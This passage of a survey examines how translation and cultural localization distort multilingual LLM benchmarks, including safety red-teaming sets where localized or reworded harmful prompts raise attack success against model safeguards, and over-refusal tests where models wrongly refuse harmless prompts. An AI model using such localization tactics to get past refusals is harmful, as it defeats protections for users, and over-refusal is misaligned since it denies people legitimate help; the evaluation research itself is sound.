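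However, the labels were based on model scores, not on anyone's reading of the Chinese. An item counted as high-residue if all three English-centric models got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three got it right in both. Some of the wrong answers were probably near misses that any rewording could have corrected. On the low-residue items, the same three models started with perfect scores, so they could only stay level or do worse. A difference of this kind would appear even if naturalness had no effect, and the study has no control rewrite that changes the wording without making it more natural.

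The human checks weakened the overall result further. On the 46 sampled items that both people approved, the average gain was 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 6.8. Together, the four estimates are compatible with a small cue effect, a small loss from unnatural wording, or both. They make a large, uniform inflation of Chinese scores unlikely, at least for these models.

### Do models prefer translated phrasing?

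A more direct way to test familiarity is to ask which of two phrasings a model finds more probable. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 English film and television subtitles whose Swedish machine translations sounded translated. For each one, a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version. The researchers then calculated the average log-probability per word that a model assigned to each sentence:

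mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i (strictly, a word or piece of a word) given the words before it, and n is the number of words. Dividing by n keeps a longer sentence from scoring lower just because of its length. The model "prefers" the version with the higher average.

The 16 models were small, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. When they were given only the Swedish, they preferred the idiomatic version in 46% to 58% of pairs. The average was 51%, so as a group they had almost no preference, although Kunz and colleagues describe the result as a bias toward translationese. Even having no preference is a poor result, because many of the machine translations also contained outright errors. The largest model, an instruction-trained Gemma-3-12B, did best.

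A preference for the literal version appeared when the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation. The models then favoured the idiomatic version in only 39% of pairs on average. Adding up to ten preceding lines of English dialogue generally raised this share, but most models still favoured the machine translation. The first experiment is more relevant to benchmarks, because a model taking a translated test usually doesn't see the English original.

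A second comparison used GPT-5 instead of the older translation system. Without seeing the English, the models preferred the idiomatic human version in only 44% of pairs on average. The annotator judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%, so this result is weaker evidence that the models prefer stilted language. All the sentences are informal dialogue, and the dataset has no results for large commercial models.

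Language models used as judges may have a stronger bias. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written text and a back-translated version of it in 30 languages. It favoured the machine version most often in languages with little training text. The machine version tended to win when its internal representation was closer to that of English and when it was easier for the model to predict from an English translation. However, the human-written texts came from Belebele, where human translators had produced them from English, so the experiment compares two kinds of translation and includes no native text.

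Training experiments show more clearly how familiarity with translated text can affect benchmark scores. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on either native web text or web text machine-translated from English. Across five European languages, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher in relative terms on standard benchmarks, many of which are translations. The models trained on native text scored higher throughout training on Norwegian idiom tests and broadcaster quizzes. On Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, the models trained on translations again scored higher late in training.

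The English source text had passed a strict quality filter, and Idahl and colleagues say that its quality could account for the whole gain. That would be a simpler explanation than the matching effect that Artetxe and colleagues found, which the gain resembles. The Norwegian results do show that a model can improve on translated tests while lagging in idiom and local knowledge.

### Two opposed predictions for harmful prompts

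Familiar wording can only help a model find the right answer in a knowledge test, but in a safety test it could make the model either more likely to recognise a request as harmful or more able to carry it out. The studies above can't show which would happen, and there are reasonable arguments for either.

A model may refuse a translated harmful prompt more often than the same request in natural wording. Most safety training is in English, and a literal translation may resemble the English prompts the model learned to refuse. If the developer made its non-English safety examples by translating English ones, the style of the test would match the training data too. Work on models' internals makes some carry-over from English plausible. Researchers can often find a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks whether it is about to refuse. *Refusal Direction is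 Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that these directions are roughly parallel in different languages, and that one derived from one language also works in others.

The second prediction is that a model refuses the translated prompt *less* often, because awkward wording can hide the harm while leaving the task clear. This seems more likely in languages where the carry-over is weak. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), whose test prompts include Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations, argues that such languages are the least protected.

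The predictions differ in ways that an experiment could check:

| Comparison with the request unchanged | If English traces trigger refusals | If awkward wording hides the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Translated or natural wording | Translated prompt refused more | Translated prompt refused less |
| Literal or idiomatic translation | Literal version refused more | Literal version refused less |
| Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | More over-refusal in translation | Less over-refusal in translation |
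| Effect on the benchmark | Model looks safer than it is | Model looks less safe than it is |

Both could be true in different languages, or for different prompts in one language, and their effects would then partly cancel out in the average. Separating them requires comparing two versions of the same request in the same language, one translated and one natural. Comparing a translated prompt with its English original isn't enough, because the language changes along with the wording.

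No published study appears to have made that comparison for harmful prompts. The closest is *Minionese* (2026), a safety benchmark whose "translationese" condition translates an English prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again, to test whether the extra traces of machine translation affect refusals. But the baseline is an ordinary translation, not native text. *Minionese* also acknowledges that the repeated translation changes the meaning, so a drop in refusals could be due to the style or a lost detail.

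*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) aims to keep the harmful intent fixed while changing the wording. Its versions include back-translated English paraphrases and machine translations into Chinese, but no Chinese prompts worded as a native speaker would word them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with culturally localized ones, but localization changes the setting as well as the phrasing.

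*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the first prediction. The researchers took 190 harmful English requests and translated only one part of each into Chinese or Spanish. In "Write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities", for instance, they translated either "Write a script" or "exploit vulnerabilities". For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, refusal rates were about 5 points higher in three of four comparisons when the harmful part stayed in English, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral Small 4 showed a significant difference of 13.7 points in Spanish, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost none. Harmful words in English may therefore trigger refusals more reliably in some models, but this doesn't show that a fully Spanish sentence with English-style phrasing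 would do the same.

Other results that seem to favour one prediction have competing explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested newer commercial models on MultiJail and found that the models behaved more safely on prompts that native speakers had rated as better translations. The low-rated prompts had often lost part of their meaning, so this is not evidence that awkward style alone reduces refusals. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused translated role-play attacks in Bengali 41.1 points more often than the English originals. They suspect the small models follow long role-play instructions less competently outside English, since even the answers that weren't refusals were less harmful.

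A direct test would adapt the rewriting experiment of Lin and colleagues. Native speakers would reword translated harmful prompts less literally without changing the request, and others would check that the two versions ask for the same thing. A third version, reworded but as literal as the original translation, would show how much rewording alone changes the answers. Graders would have to count refusals, harmful answers and deflections separately.

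Such a test would also need many prompts. If naturalness changed the refusal verdict on one prompt in ten, in either direction, MultiJail's 315 prompts would give a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference in refusal rates for each model and language. That is too wide to detect an effect the size of those in the Chinese study. A 1-point margin would take about 3,800 prompts.

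## Mistranslated and softened items

Unlike stilted wording, a mistranslation changes the meaning of the question. In one item from MMLU, the English exam that was translated to create MMMLU, the answer "Wrong" means morally wrong. The French version uses "Faux", which means factually false, and a model that had answered the item correctly in English answered it incorrectly in French.

These errors fall into five types. The table shows how each type usually affects two scores: how safe a model looks on harmful prompts, and how often it seems to over-refuse harmless ones.

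| Error | Example | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense or lost negation | "Shoot" a portrait becomes shoot dead | Looks safer if the harm disappears | Over-refusal rises if the prompt becomes harmful |
| Lost ambiguity | "Kill" a process becomes "end" a process | Looks safer if a euphemism becomes explicit | Over-refusal falls |
| Changed severity | A neutral word becomes a slur | Looks safer if the wording gets harsher | Over-refusal rises if the wording gets harsher |
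| Broken answer options | Two options become identical | Accuracy falls in multiple-choice tests | Same |
| Translator refusal or softening | An apology replaces the translation | Looks safer if the apology stays in the set, usually less safe if the item is dropped | Over-refusal falls |

Softening can also make a model look less safe, if the milder wording leaves the harmful request intact.

### The cost of errors in knowledge tests

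The effect of mistranslation is easiest to measure in tests with right answers. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) translated 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous knowledge into Spanish, once with Azure Translator and once with GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 answer the English and Spanish versions.

GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in the Azure version. Two experts found translation faults in 59 of them. In a question about an English landscape painter, Azure translated the correct option, John Constable, as "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" is a Spanish word for constable), and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. Another question was about the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for US population growth that has no Spanish equivalent.

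After the experts corrected the faulty translations, GPT-4 answered about half of the 69 questions correctly. On questions GPT-4 had translated itself, the corrections fixed only about a quarter of the failures. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without corrections, but the researchers did not rerun uncorrected questions as a control. They also looked only at questions that GPT-4 had got wrong in Spanish, so they could not find translation errors that made a question easier.

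*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) covered more languages and models. It used EU20, a set of five English tests that the DeepL service had translated into 20 European languages. Experts could not read all the translations, so the researchers first tested whether programs could mark the errors instead.

Professional translators, one per language, marked the faulty passages in 25 items in each of nine languages. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program that estimates translation quality and marks errors, then did the same. Their marks counted as matching a translator's if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter passage. GPT-5.2 came closest to the translators, with an F1 score of 0.55, followed by xCOMET-XXL (0.28), Mistral-Large (0.23), GPT-4o-mini (0.15) and Llama 4 (0.13). GPT-5.2 found only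 44% of the passages the translators had marked, and its F1 score ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian.

GPT-5.2 scored much higher, 0.95, on the simpler question of whether an item contained any error. But the experts marked about six passages per item on average, so a program that flagged every item would probably have scored well too. Each language had one expert, so it is also unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

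To estimate the cost of the errors, the researchers took 651 translated items from MMLU, a science test and a set of maths word problems. Eight open models answered them in translation and in English. The researchers then fitted this equation:

probability of a correct answer = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the English original is faulty, for example because it contradicts itself. E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model. The β values are weights estimated from the data, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

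Changing T from 0 to 1 lowered predicted accuracy by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. The 95% intervals for these estimates all excluded zero. With xCOMET-XXL's marks, the corresponding drops were 4.6 and 6.2 points, and the interval for the 4.6-point drop just reached zero. Faults in the English originals lowered predicted accuracy by about 3.5 to 3.8 points across all items, but most of those intervals included zero.

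GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the translated observations as having an error. Each error lowered the observation's score by 6.8 points, which lowers the overall score by about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8).

These are correlations, and an item that is hard to translate may also be harder to answer in another language for other reasons. But the programs missed many errors, and if some of the items they treated as clean were faulty, the true effect is probably larger.

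Thellmann and colleagues also report that removing the errors would leave the ranking of the eight models almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that translation errors don't affect rankings, because the equation has only one weight for T. It applies nearly the same penalty to every model, so it could hardly have changed their order.

The 6-to-8-point estimate cannot be carried over to safety tests, where an error can also raise the score.

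### Merged options and lost negations

Translation can make two options in a multiple-choice item identical. In a Slovenian MMLU item about moral scenarios, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno" ("not wrong, not wrong"). A model that held the second view could pick either option, but only one would count as correct. An opinion questionnaire has no correct answers, so the same error there would not show up as a drop in accuracy. To prevent such errors, *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, instructed its translation model to keep option labels unchanged and not to make any choice obviously right or invalid.

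Translation can also drop a negation. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, found a way to detect this without a human reader. They reversed short English premises from a reasoning test by adding or removing "not", then translated the original and reversed versions separately. If both came out as the same sentence, at least one translation was wrong.

Three small open translation models gave a sentence and its negation the same Swahili translation in 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs, or 9% to 16%. In Spanish, none of the three did this for more than five pairs. One model gave the same Swahili sentence for "refrigerator does cause ham_to_cook" and its negation. Premises like this are odd English, so the rate may be lower for ordinary prompts. When Wang and Hu replaced the underscores with spaces, the number of identical translations among the affected pairs fell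 from 63 to 31, though a change in how they ran the model may explain part of the drop.

A negation lost in translation can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one. "How do I keep my neighbour's dog from eating rat poison?" could become a request for help poisoning the dog. A model would be right to refuse the mistranslated prompt, but an over-refusal test would count the refusal as a failure.

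### Translators that refuse or soften

To translate a harmful prompt, a language model has to write that prompt in another language, which is close to what its safety training taught it not to do. It may refuse or produce a milder version. Refusals are fairly easy to find, but milder versions are harder to find because they pass format checks and can read well.

Even ordinary text can trigger refusals. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes a test on general-purpose sentences in which GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. All the blocked sentences involved subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish, but the safety filter blocked it in Czech.

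Dropping the prompts that a translator refuses to translate can change the score by itself. Suppose a model refuses all 60 of the blatant prompts in a set of 100 and gives harmful answers to 10 of the 40 subtler ones. Its attack success rate is 10%. If the translator refuses to translate 20 of the blatant prompts and the benchmark's makers drop them, the rate rises to 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

The usual solution is to translate harmful text with a conventional translation system, which has no safety training. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a project to build training data in which a classifier picked out the unsafe samples, about 5% of the total. Google's translation service translated these, and a language model translated the rest. In a benchmark, this would give harmful and harmless prompts different translation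 styles, which could partly cause a difference in refusals between the two groups.

Another solution is to retrain the translator. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to translate toxic posts into English, and additional training on translation examples lowered the model's refusal rate in all 17 languages. Human annotators checked a sample of posts for which an automatic detector had flagged the original model's output as a refusal. The retrained model had translated all of these posts. But only 40% of the flagged cases in the Arabic sample were real refusals, so automatic counts of refusals can be far too high.

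Neither solution guarantees that the translation is as harsh as the original. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the loss of harmful intent as a problem with translated safety data. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method meant to keep the tone when translating Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Annotators choose and rank translations that preserve the slang and offensiveness, which then serve as examples in the translation model's prompt.

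The effect of softening also depends on the grading. A judge given only the answer will count a harmless reply to a softened prompt as safe, but a judge also given the original English prompt, as in Al Sahili and colleagues' design, may count the same reply as compliance.

### Toxicity added by mistake

Translation systems sometimes add offensive language that is not in the source text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's 200-language translation system, calls this *added toxicity*. It can happen when the system mistranslates a word or inserts one that has no counterpart in the source.

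*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured how often translation added toxicity to more than 472,000 English sentences about demographic groups, translated into 164 languages. The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% by language and tended to be highest in low-resource languages. Sentences about sexual orientation, gender and disability were among the worst affected. A human check in eight languages confirmed that translation was adding toxicity. Translation systems have improved since 2022, so the rates may now be lower.

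If translation adds a slur to a neutral prompt in a test of over-refusal or stereotypes, a model could refuse because of the slur rather than the original question. There seems to be no comparable count of how often translation removes toxicity, although that error matters more for sets of harmful prompts.

### Double meanings in over-refusal tests

Many over-refusal prompts are harmless sentences that contain an alarming word. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports XSTest's finding that models' overreaction to particular words was a main cause of false refusals. The prompt "How do I kill a process on my computer?" tests for this, because a model that reacts to "kill" may refuse a routine technical question.

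The usual German translation is "Wie beende ich einen Prozess auf meinem Computer?", where "beenden" means "to end". The translation is good, but it is useless as a test item because it loses the alarming word "kill". Spanish programmers say "matar un proceso", using the ordinary verb for killing, so a Spanish translation can keep the double meaning and still work as a test.

A prompt that relies on a homonym, a word with unrelated meanings such as "band" (a group of musicians or a strip of material), will almost always lose its ambiguity in translation. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) found that in more than 99.8% of cases, a given translation of an English homonym was used for only one of its meanings. Related senses, such as killing a person and killing a process, share a translation more often. Ambiguous sentence structure is also hard to keep. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026)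 includes a Latin sentence whose meaning depends on where the reader pauses, and most models failed to preserve the ambiguity in German.

Suppose an English set has 100 harmless prompts, 40 of which depend on a double meaning. A model refuses 12 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60, so its over-refusal rate is 15%. The German translation removes the double meaning from 30 prompts, and the model now answers all 30. If it is just as sensitive to alarming words in German, it refuses 3 of the 10 prompts that still have a double meaning and 3 of the other 60. Its over-refusal rate falls to 6%, even though the model is equally sensitive in both languages.

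A translator can also pick the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. "How do I shoot a model in low light?" is a question about photography, but translating "shoot" as the German verb "erschießen" turns it into a harmful prompt about shooting someone dead. The correct verb, "fotografieren", removes the ambiguity.

When a harmless prompt loses its harmful-sounding double meaning in translation, models should refuse it less often, yet Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal rose in Al Sahili and colleagues' tests. The scores alone don't show whether the model's real over-refusal was even higher than measured or some of the translated prompts had become harmful.

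One alternative is to choose prompts by how models react to them in each language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selects prompts that bring models close to refusing for its multilingual set, and over-refusal rates rose in every language tested. But this filter could also favour prompts that mistranslation has made harmful, so someone still has to read them.

### A six-language test of harmful prompts

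*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) reports a small experiment meant to check whether translation noise could explain a safety gap. A small version of Meta's translation system translated prompts from HarmBench, an English set of harmful requests, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B answered them, and a small safety classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded requests for copyrighted text because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics.

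The remaining 75 prompts produced no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Most of the unsafe answers came from the 25 prompts that pair a request with background text. The difference from English was statistically significant (p = 0.0013), but the test treated the 375 answers as independent even though they came from the same 75 prompts.

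To check for translation noise, Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed. The threshold was 0.3 on chrF, a 0-to-1 score of the overlap in short sequences of letters. This filter changed the unsafe rate in each language by at most 2.4 points, so translations on which the two systems clearly disagreed do not explain most of the gap.

But the filter can't detect errors that both translators make, and 0.3 is a low threshold. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" would easily pass it. In Wang and Hu's study, one of the models that translated opposite premises into identical Swahili was the same size and from the same translation family.

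Gaikwad calls the unsafe rates a lower bound, because another study found that safety classifiers did worse on fully localized African prompts. But the classifier may have mislabelled some harmless answers among the 35, and mistranslation can push the rate in either direction. No native speaker has checked the 35 answers and their prompts, although reading them all would take only an afternoon.

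## Harm scenarios that keep their foreign setting

An error-free translation can still describe a scenario set in the wrong country. Suppose an English prompt requests help opening a bank account with a stolen Social Security number. A flawless Korean version still concerns an American identifier and American banks, whereas a fraudster in Seoul would more likely ask about a resident registration number. References to agencies, laws, exams, political groups and slurs cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 MultiJail prompts for cultural or conceptual mismatches and found that 12 had at least one.

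A foreign setting can raise or lower a model's safety score. A model that learned to refuse fraud mostly from American examples may refuse a request involving a Social Security number but help with one involving the Korean equivalent, because it doesn't associate the local identifier with fraud. The translated prompt then makes the model look safer than it is for Koreans. Similarly, a model may recognise an American slur in a Thai prompt but miss a Thai one. But a model with little knowledge of Korean banks may give a detailed answer about America and a useless one about Korea, so the translated prompt makes it look less safe than it is for Koreans.

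Whether a request is harmful at all can also depend on the setting. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for adapting harmful prompts to new countries, gives the example of flag burning, which is protected speech in some countries and a crime in others.

### Crossing language with setting

An English prompt about America and a Korean prompt about Korea differ in both language and country. XL-SafetyBench uses prompts specific to each country, and Choi and colleagues say their results cannot separate the effect of country from that of language.

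*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates language from setting by writing requests in every combination of the two. The benchmark has 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, covering weapons, political violence, crime and leaked military information. Of these, 670 mention particular places, institutions or events. Native Korean speakers produced English and Korean versions of these, each with an American and a Korean setting. For the Korean setting, they replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, such as the Anheung Test Site for the American test site at Groom Lake. The other 565 requests have no local references, so each has only one English and one Korean version.

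A panel of three LLM judges checked each answer against up to seven yes/no questions about harmful content, each weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. An answer's score is the weighted share of questions with a "yes", and a refusal scores zero. The average over all requests gives a harm score, H, from 0 to 100. Three quantities follow from it:

language effect = H(English) − H(Korean), on the 565 requests with no local references

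setting effect = ½ × {[H(English, US) − H(English, Korea)] + [H(Korean, US) − H(Korean, Korea)]}

interaction = [H(English, US) − H(Korean, US)] − [H(English, Korea) − H(Korean, Korea)]

The first two are positive if the model gives less harmful answers in Korean, or about Korea. The interaction is positive if switching to Korean lowers the harm score less when the request is about Korea. A hypothetical model might have these harm scores:

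| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 |
| Korean | 28 | 27 |

The model's setting effect is the average of 6 and 1, or 3.5 points. Switching to Korean lowers its score by 12 points in the American setting and by 7 in the Korean one, an interaction of +5 points. A translated benchmark contains only the American setting, so it would show a language effect of 12 points, although the effect for requests about Korea is only 7.

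Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four Korean models. On average, the language effect was about 10 points and the setting effect about 4. (One passage of the paper describes the setting effect as coming from the English versions alone.) The Korean setting lowered the harm score of all 14 models in English and of 11 in Korean, so most models looked slightly less safe on translated American scenarios than on Korean ones. Two Korean models, K-EXAONE (+7.7) and Kanana 2 (+7.0), had a statistically significant interaction between language and setting after correction for multiple tests. No model had a significant interaction in the other direction.

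These results surprised the researchers, who had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards trained on Western examples. One explanation is that experts had refined the prompts through repeated attempts on American models, using tactics meant to get around refusals. Prompts tuned this way may become less effective when a translator changes the wording or details.

To check, Lee and colleagues removed the tactics and left short, direct requests. The average language effect, now measured by the share of requests the models complied with, shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five open models outside the Korean group complied more often, by 6.0 points. So the open models' apparent caution in Korean depended on the tactics in the prompts. The setting effect could depend on them too, since an attack refined with American details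 may fail with Korean ones for reasons unrelated to how well the model guards against Korean harms.

General caution also contributed. Models refused the harmless counterparts of these prompts more often in the Korean versions, in some cases about twice as often. But when the researchers excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean.

### The same comparison in African languages

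TukaBench also allows a comparison of language and setting, because it has English versions of both its translated and its adapted prompts. Akinode and colleagues started with 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench. One version of these prompts keeps the Western setting. The other is adapted to African settings, and translators adjusted its details for each language, such as by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one for Swahili.

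These results are for direct prompting, in which the model gets the prompt as written. An LLM judge labelled each answer "jailbroken" (harmful), "refused" or "deflected". The table averages the published results of nine models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8. It shows English separately from the seven African languages, whereas the paper's averages for these two sets combine them. Grok-3 has no isiXhosa results.

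| Language and setting | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Western | 5.8% | 92.4% | 1.8% |
| English, African | 17.0% | 76.0% | 7.0% |
| African languages, Western | 15.3% | 74.2% | 10.5% |
| African languages, African | 20.5% | 59.3% | 20.2% |

In the African languages, adaptation raised attack success by 5.2 points. The rate rose for all nine models, from 1.0 point for DeepSeek-3.2 to 13.1 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2, attack success rose from 2.9% to 11.4%. A translated benchmark would therefore make these models look safer than they are on the adapted prompts.

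Adaptation raised attack success by 11.2 points in English, about twice its effect in African languages, so the increase doesn't depend on the prompt being in an African language. Moving from English to African languages raised attack success by 9.5 points when the prompts had a Western setting, but by only 3.5 when they had an African one. Someone who saw only the translated prompts would attribute the 9.5-point gap to the languages, even though it is much smaller when the requests are about Africa.

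Attack success measures only part of the change. In the African languages, adaptation lowered the refusal rate by 14.9 points. An increase in harmful answers accounts for about a third of that drop, and an increase in deflections accounts for the rest. For GPT-4o in Amharic, deflections rose from 9% to 30%.

Poor understanding of the language would explain the higher deflection rates in African languages, but not why deflection also rose in English, from 1.8% to 7.0%. The models may have known too little about the local institutions to answer properly. Some adapted prompts may also have been less clearly harmful, so a relevant answer was neither a refusal nor obvious help with a crime.

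As further evidence that the setting matters, Akinode and colleagues point to their 343 prompts about African life, which had attack success rates similar to those of the adapted prompts. This is weak support, because they had used GPT-5.2 to filter out prompts it easily refused, which would raise attack success whatever the setting. The labels are also uncertain, since the judge agreed with the majority of native speakers only 65% of the time in a sample of answers in six African languages.

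### Local names and local detail

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026), by a different team from the makers of XL-SafetyBench, compared culturally adapted prompts with direct translations within each of four languages. The study adapted prompts with the *CAGE* method, which replaces the details of an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as "target" or "location". A language model then writes a new prompt using local material from news articles, laws and online forums. Each language had 500 adapted prompts and 500 direct translations of the same English originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both kinds, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

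The four models tested were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Adaptation raised attack success for every model in every language, by 9.3 points on average. The average rate rose from 29.1% to 38.2% in Korean, from 25.9% to 33.8% in Japanese, from 36.0% to 47.8% in Thai and from 51.6% to 60.1% in Khmer. Gemma-3-12B had the largest average increase (about 15 points) and Llama-3.1-8B the smallest (about 7).

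The researchers also divided the prompts into 12 categories of harm. Attack success rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of category and language. It fell most for Korean misinformation (15.5 points) and Khmer illegal activities (9.2 points). The categories average about 42 prompts each, so a difference of less than about 10 points in a single combination could easily be due to chance.

As a check that the adapted prompts were more local, GPT-4.1 rated the "cultural depth" of both sets from 0 to 3. Direct translations averaged between 0.04 and 0.42 depending on the language, and adapted prompts between 1.40 and 2.51. But the adapted prompts also scored higher when GPT-4.1 rated, from 0 to 5, how fully each prompt contained the elements of its harm category. In Japanese, the translated prompts for toxic language averaged 0.56 and the adapted ones 4.25. For sexual content, the averages were 1.43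 and 4.83. These two categories also had the largest increases in attack success in Japanese, 14.1 and 20.0 points.

Many of the translated Japanese prompts in those categories may barely have been requests for the harm, and a harmless answer to such a prompt is weak evidence about the model's safeguards. Weak requests can't explain the whole effect, though, because in Korean the two kinds of prompt had similar ratings (4.17 and 4.62) and attack success still rose by 9.1 points.

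An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues helps to separate the effect of local names from that of local detail. They gave four small models four kinds of Korean prompt: direct translations, fixed templates that people filled with Korean names and places, prompts that GPT-4.1 adapted from its own knowledge, and prompts made with the full *CAGE* method, which draws on outside material. Compared with direct translation, average attack success rose by 0.6 points with the templates, 2.4 with GPT-4.1's adaptations and 10.8 with the full method. The templates also had a more rigid sentence structure, so the comparison isn't perfect, but Korean names alone seem to have made little difference.

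Kim and colleagues argue that attacks succeed more often because the models lack cultural knowledge, not simply because the prompts contain more detail. Adding Korean detail to Korean prompts raised the attack success rate against Llama-3.1 from 32.4% to 43.8%, but adding detail to English prompts about America and the West lowered it from 16.7% to 8.6%, probably because the detail made the danger easier to recognise.

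That is good evidence about Llama, but the other two models fit the argument less well. Extra detail raised attack success in English too, from 13.6% to 21.9% for EXAONE, a Korean model, and from 3.5% to 6.9% for Gemma 2. The paper's largest figure, a "culture effect" of 35 points for Llama, compares detailed Korean prompts about Korea with detailed English prompts about the West. It therefore combines the effects of language and setting, and the experiment has no equally detailed Korean prompts about America to separate them.

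### Replacing one phrase in a fixed request

*How I Aligned Your Model* changes much less of each prompt. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, contains 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, including English. A language model replaces the phrases that make a request harmful with labelled blanks and translates the rest. It then fills the blanks with either generic harmful phrases or local ones, such as the name of an extremist group from the region. The local phrases come from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organisations, events and institutions that a model generated for each language.

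The table gives the attack success for five of the eight models in the main results. The other three were below 2% in all three columns.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |

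On the English results alone, Olmo would look perfectly safe on these requests and Llama would look the worst of the five models. After translation, Olmo gave more harmful answers than any other model in the table, and Llama gave fewer than all but Gemma. Part of the change may come from rewording, because the English column uses the original prompts, while the translated prompts went through the blank-filling process.

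In a paired comparison across languages, localization lowered attack success for 5 of 7 models on HarmBench and for 6 of 7 on a second set of 500 requests. The size of the effect is harder to estimate because the model filling in the blanks could not find a suitable local phrase for every one. There are only 9,463 localized HarmBench prompts, about 160 per language, while each of the 200 requests can have up to 15 translated versions in each language. The averages in the table may therefore cover different mixtures of requests. Localization *raised* attack success for an instruction-trained Olmo model in the paired comparison, so Olmo's fall from 13.7% to 11.9% may not be due to localization.

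When the surrounding words stayed the same, local and generic phrases led to harmful answers about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that got harmful answers with at least one kind of phrase, 40% to 45% got them with both. Of those that got harmful answers with only one kind, about 45% did so only with the local phrase.

For example, suppose 100 requests fail with at least one kind of phrase and the overlap is 0.42. Then 42 fail with both, about 26 only with the local phrase and about 32 only with the generic one. A translated benchmark would miss the 26 and a localized one would miss the 32, so neither can replace the other.

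The paper correctly concludes that localized data reveals failures that translation misses, but a second batch of generic phrases might reveal nearly as many. It also reports that a model's answer to the same request often changed with the phrase in the blank, and that testing only one phrase per template missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. Without a comparison between two sets of generic phrases, it is unclear how many of the 26 failures are due to the local setting and how many to ordinary variation in wording.

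### Refusal signals in small models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether a prompt's setting has an effect inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They translated harmful prompts literally from an English set, Do-Not-Answer, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote localized versions.

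The researchers took each model's English refusal direction, *e*, to be the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless English prompts. They then calculated the corresponding difference, *t*, for each African language and each kind of prompt, and asked how much of the English signal it contained:

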